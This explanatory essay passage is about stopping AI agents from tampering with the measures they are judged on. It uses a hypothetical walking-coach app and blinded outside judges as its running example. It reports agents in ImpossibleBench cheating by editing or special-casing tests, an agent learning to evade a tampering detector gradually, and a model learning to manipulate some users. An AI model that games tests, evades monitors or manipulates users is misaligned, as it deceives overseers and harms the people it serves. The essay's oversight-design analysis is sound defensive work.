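The most direct way to stop measurement tampering is to restrict access to the measuring instrument. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave programming agents tests that contradicted the task, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored their ordinary performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write special code for the tested cases. Similarly, a coach judged on a client's step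 count could be given read-only access to a sealed pedometer. The coach could use the readings to plan walks and couldn't double the count, but could still arrange a charity walk for the final week.

Measuring on several dates would expose the charity walk. Some of the dates should be random and unknown to the coach, and at least one should come after the coach's contact with the user has ended, as in Google's post-periods. More people will have dropped out by each later date, so the company has to follow up those who have stopped using the app.

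At least one of these checks should be kept out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against an imperfect monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that the monitor misses survives. In the apple simulation, an agent that lost reward whenever a tampering detector fired learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Uesato and colleagues suggest using detectors to decide whether to release a system. This selects for undetected behaviour much less strongly than training does, but a company that rejected dozens of versions until one passed would again be selecting for whatever the check misses.

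### Comparing users with judges who never met the agent

If an agent may have influenced the people who rate it, the company can also get a rating from someone the agent has never spoken to. Similarly, in some medical trials, the people who assess patients don't know who received which treatment. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, concludes from comparisons within the same trials that assessors who know which treatment a patient received probably overestimate the benefits. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* notes that this bias, which can be unconscious, often favours the new treatment.

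How much unblinded assessors bias a result depends on what they are judging. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, odds ratios were on average 36% lower when assessors were unblinded than when they were blinded, which made the treatments look more effective. The difference was negligible when subjective and objective outcomes were analysed together. An outside judge is therefore likely to matter more for the satisfaction survey than for a sealed pedometer.

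The comparison is limited because assessors in these trials were biased by their expectations and had not received the treatment themselves. The coach's users have received three months of messages, which could change them much more.

Here is an invented example of how a company could measure that change. It recruits people who want to walk more, has them all record their goals, and randomly gives half of them the coach. On day 90, everyone rates their own results from 1 to 5. Outside judges then rate the same results against the goals each person recorded at the start. The judges see measurements the coach could not alter, but not the coach's messages or summaries, and they don't know who had the coach.

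| Group | Users' rating | Outside judges' rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the coach | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Without the coach | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

The excess gap is

(4.4 − 3.6) − (3.9 − 3.8) = 0.7 points

The coach improved users' results by 0.5 points according to their own ratings but made them worse by 0.2 points according to the judges, so a company that looked only at the user survey would keep the coach.

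The second group is necessary because users and judges may disagree for reasons unrelated to the coach. Users may be kinder to themselves than strangers are, or forget what they wrote on day 1. Chance decided who got the coach, so these reasons should affect both groups about equally, and the 0.1-point gap shows how large their effect is. The coach caused the remaining 0.7 points. The judges applied the same recorded goals in both groups, so the most obvious explanation is that the coach changed how its users judge their results.

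But such a change can be legitimate, because some users may have learned from the coach that their original goal was unwise. A woman who now walks 6,000 steps to protect her knee may rightly give herself a 5, while a judge who compares 6,000 with her recorded goal of 8,000 gives her a 3. Similarly, *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* mentions that recovery and education about an illness may alter how psychiatric patients view their symptoms and answer questions about them.

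Users may also know things that the judges don't. If the coach helped them sleep better or relieved their back pain, they have good reason to be pleased, but the judges can't learn about these benefits from the step log and the original goals. In that case the gap comes from what the judges couldn't see, and it could appear even if nobody's standards had changed.

The company can test these explanations separately. It could show people in both groups their own goals and step logs and ask them to rate their results again. If the coached group's ratings fall to 4.1 and the other group's stay at 3.9, the excess gap shrinks to 0.4, which suggests that mistaken memories accounted for about 0.3 points. The company could then ask everyone standard questions about sleep and pain and show the judges the answers. If the judges' ratings for the coached group rise towards the users' own, private knowledge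 explains part of the gap. For users who changed their goals, an independent physiotherapist could check whether their reasons are sound. The company could also repeat the survey some months after contact with the coach ends, since approval that depends on daily encouragement may fade.

The trial would need enough people to estimate the excess gap precisely. If the difference between a person's own rating and the judge's has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the excess gap would run from about 0.5 to 0.9 points with 200 people in each group, and from about 0.1 to 1.3 points with 20.

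An excess gap of zero wouldn't clear the coach either. If the coach had falsified the step record, it would have misled users and judges alike. If the users it failed had all left, neither rating would include them. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate. If a coach raised the ratings of 2% of its users from 1 to 5 and affected nobody else's, the average gap would grow by only 0.08 points. To find them, the company would have to look for the largest individual gaps and read the coach's messages to those users.
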